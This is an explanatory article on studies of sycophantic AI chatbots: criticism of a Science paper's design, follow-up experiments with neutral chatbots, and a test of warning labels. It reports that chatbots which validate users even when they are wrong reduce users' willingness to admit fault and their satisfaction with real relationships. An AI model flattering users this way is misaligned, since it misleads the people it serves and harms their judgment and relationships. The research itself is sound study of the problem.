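Lee told Education Week (2026) that how someone feels is always worth acknowledging, but that the thoughts and actions that follow may not be constructive, and "AI isn't making that distinction". Lee suggested an AI that also asks what the other person might be feeling, or tells the user to close the chat and talk in person. Lee wants AI that "expands people's judgment and perspectives rather than narrows it".

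### Criticism and later evidence

The most serious weakness of the experiments is that they compared an AI that approved of the user with one that disapproved, and included no neutral version. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

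A later study on which Lee is fourth author, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The *Science* paper measured different outcomes, so this result does not overturn it. But the result is evidence against the idea that flattery works by narrowing people's perspective, and it makes the lack of a neutral group in the *Science* paper more important.

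Outside researchers pointed out other limits. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer use, told Scientific American that the effects, which the study tested only in brief interactions, could compound over time. Calacci also noted that small changes in wording can reverse a model's moral judgment. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, Mikel Galar of the Public University of Navarra called the evidence solid but wanted more diverse samples. All the participants were English speakers in the United States, and the paper warns that the results may not hold where social norms differ.

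Ibrahim and colleagues studied effects over time by following 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, but it suggests that the consequences can outlast a single chat. Lee and Cheng are among the authors, so the study is not independent confirmation.

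Nobody has checked whether participants in the *Science* experiments later apologised to anyone. The closest evidence comes from the story experiments, in which participants wrote a message to the other character. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Writing to an imaginary relative has no consequences, so the difference in real life could be smaller.

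The scores also do not describe today's chatbots, because the team tested the models between March and September 2025 and companies have since replaced them. The experiments on people depend less on the model, because the researchers set the AI's attitude themselves. Their relevance depends on whether ordinary chatbots still behave like the sycophantic version, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when the team gave them the same conversations.

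An independent experiment from October 2026 is consistent with these findings. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that participants liked the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one.

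Lee's first sycophancy paper with a Microsoft affiliation, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested a possible remedy. In the study, 2,610 people talked to the sycophantic chatbot from the *Science* paper about a real conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. According to the author note, Lee helped conceive the study, carry it out and edit the paper, and both Lee and Khadpe work for Microsoft.

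The warning slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but it had no clear effect on their belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The researchers had decided in advance to treat effects below 0.15 standard deviations as negligible. For people's belief that they were right, the margin of error includes a benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the explicit warnings may help a little. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues have good reason to tell lawmakers who favour such labels to test them first, and to ask developers to change the models themselves.
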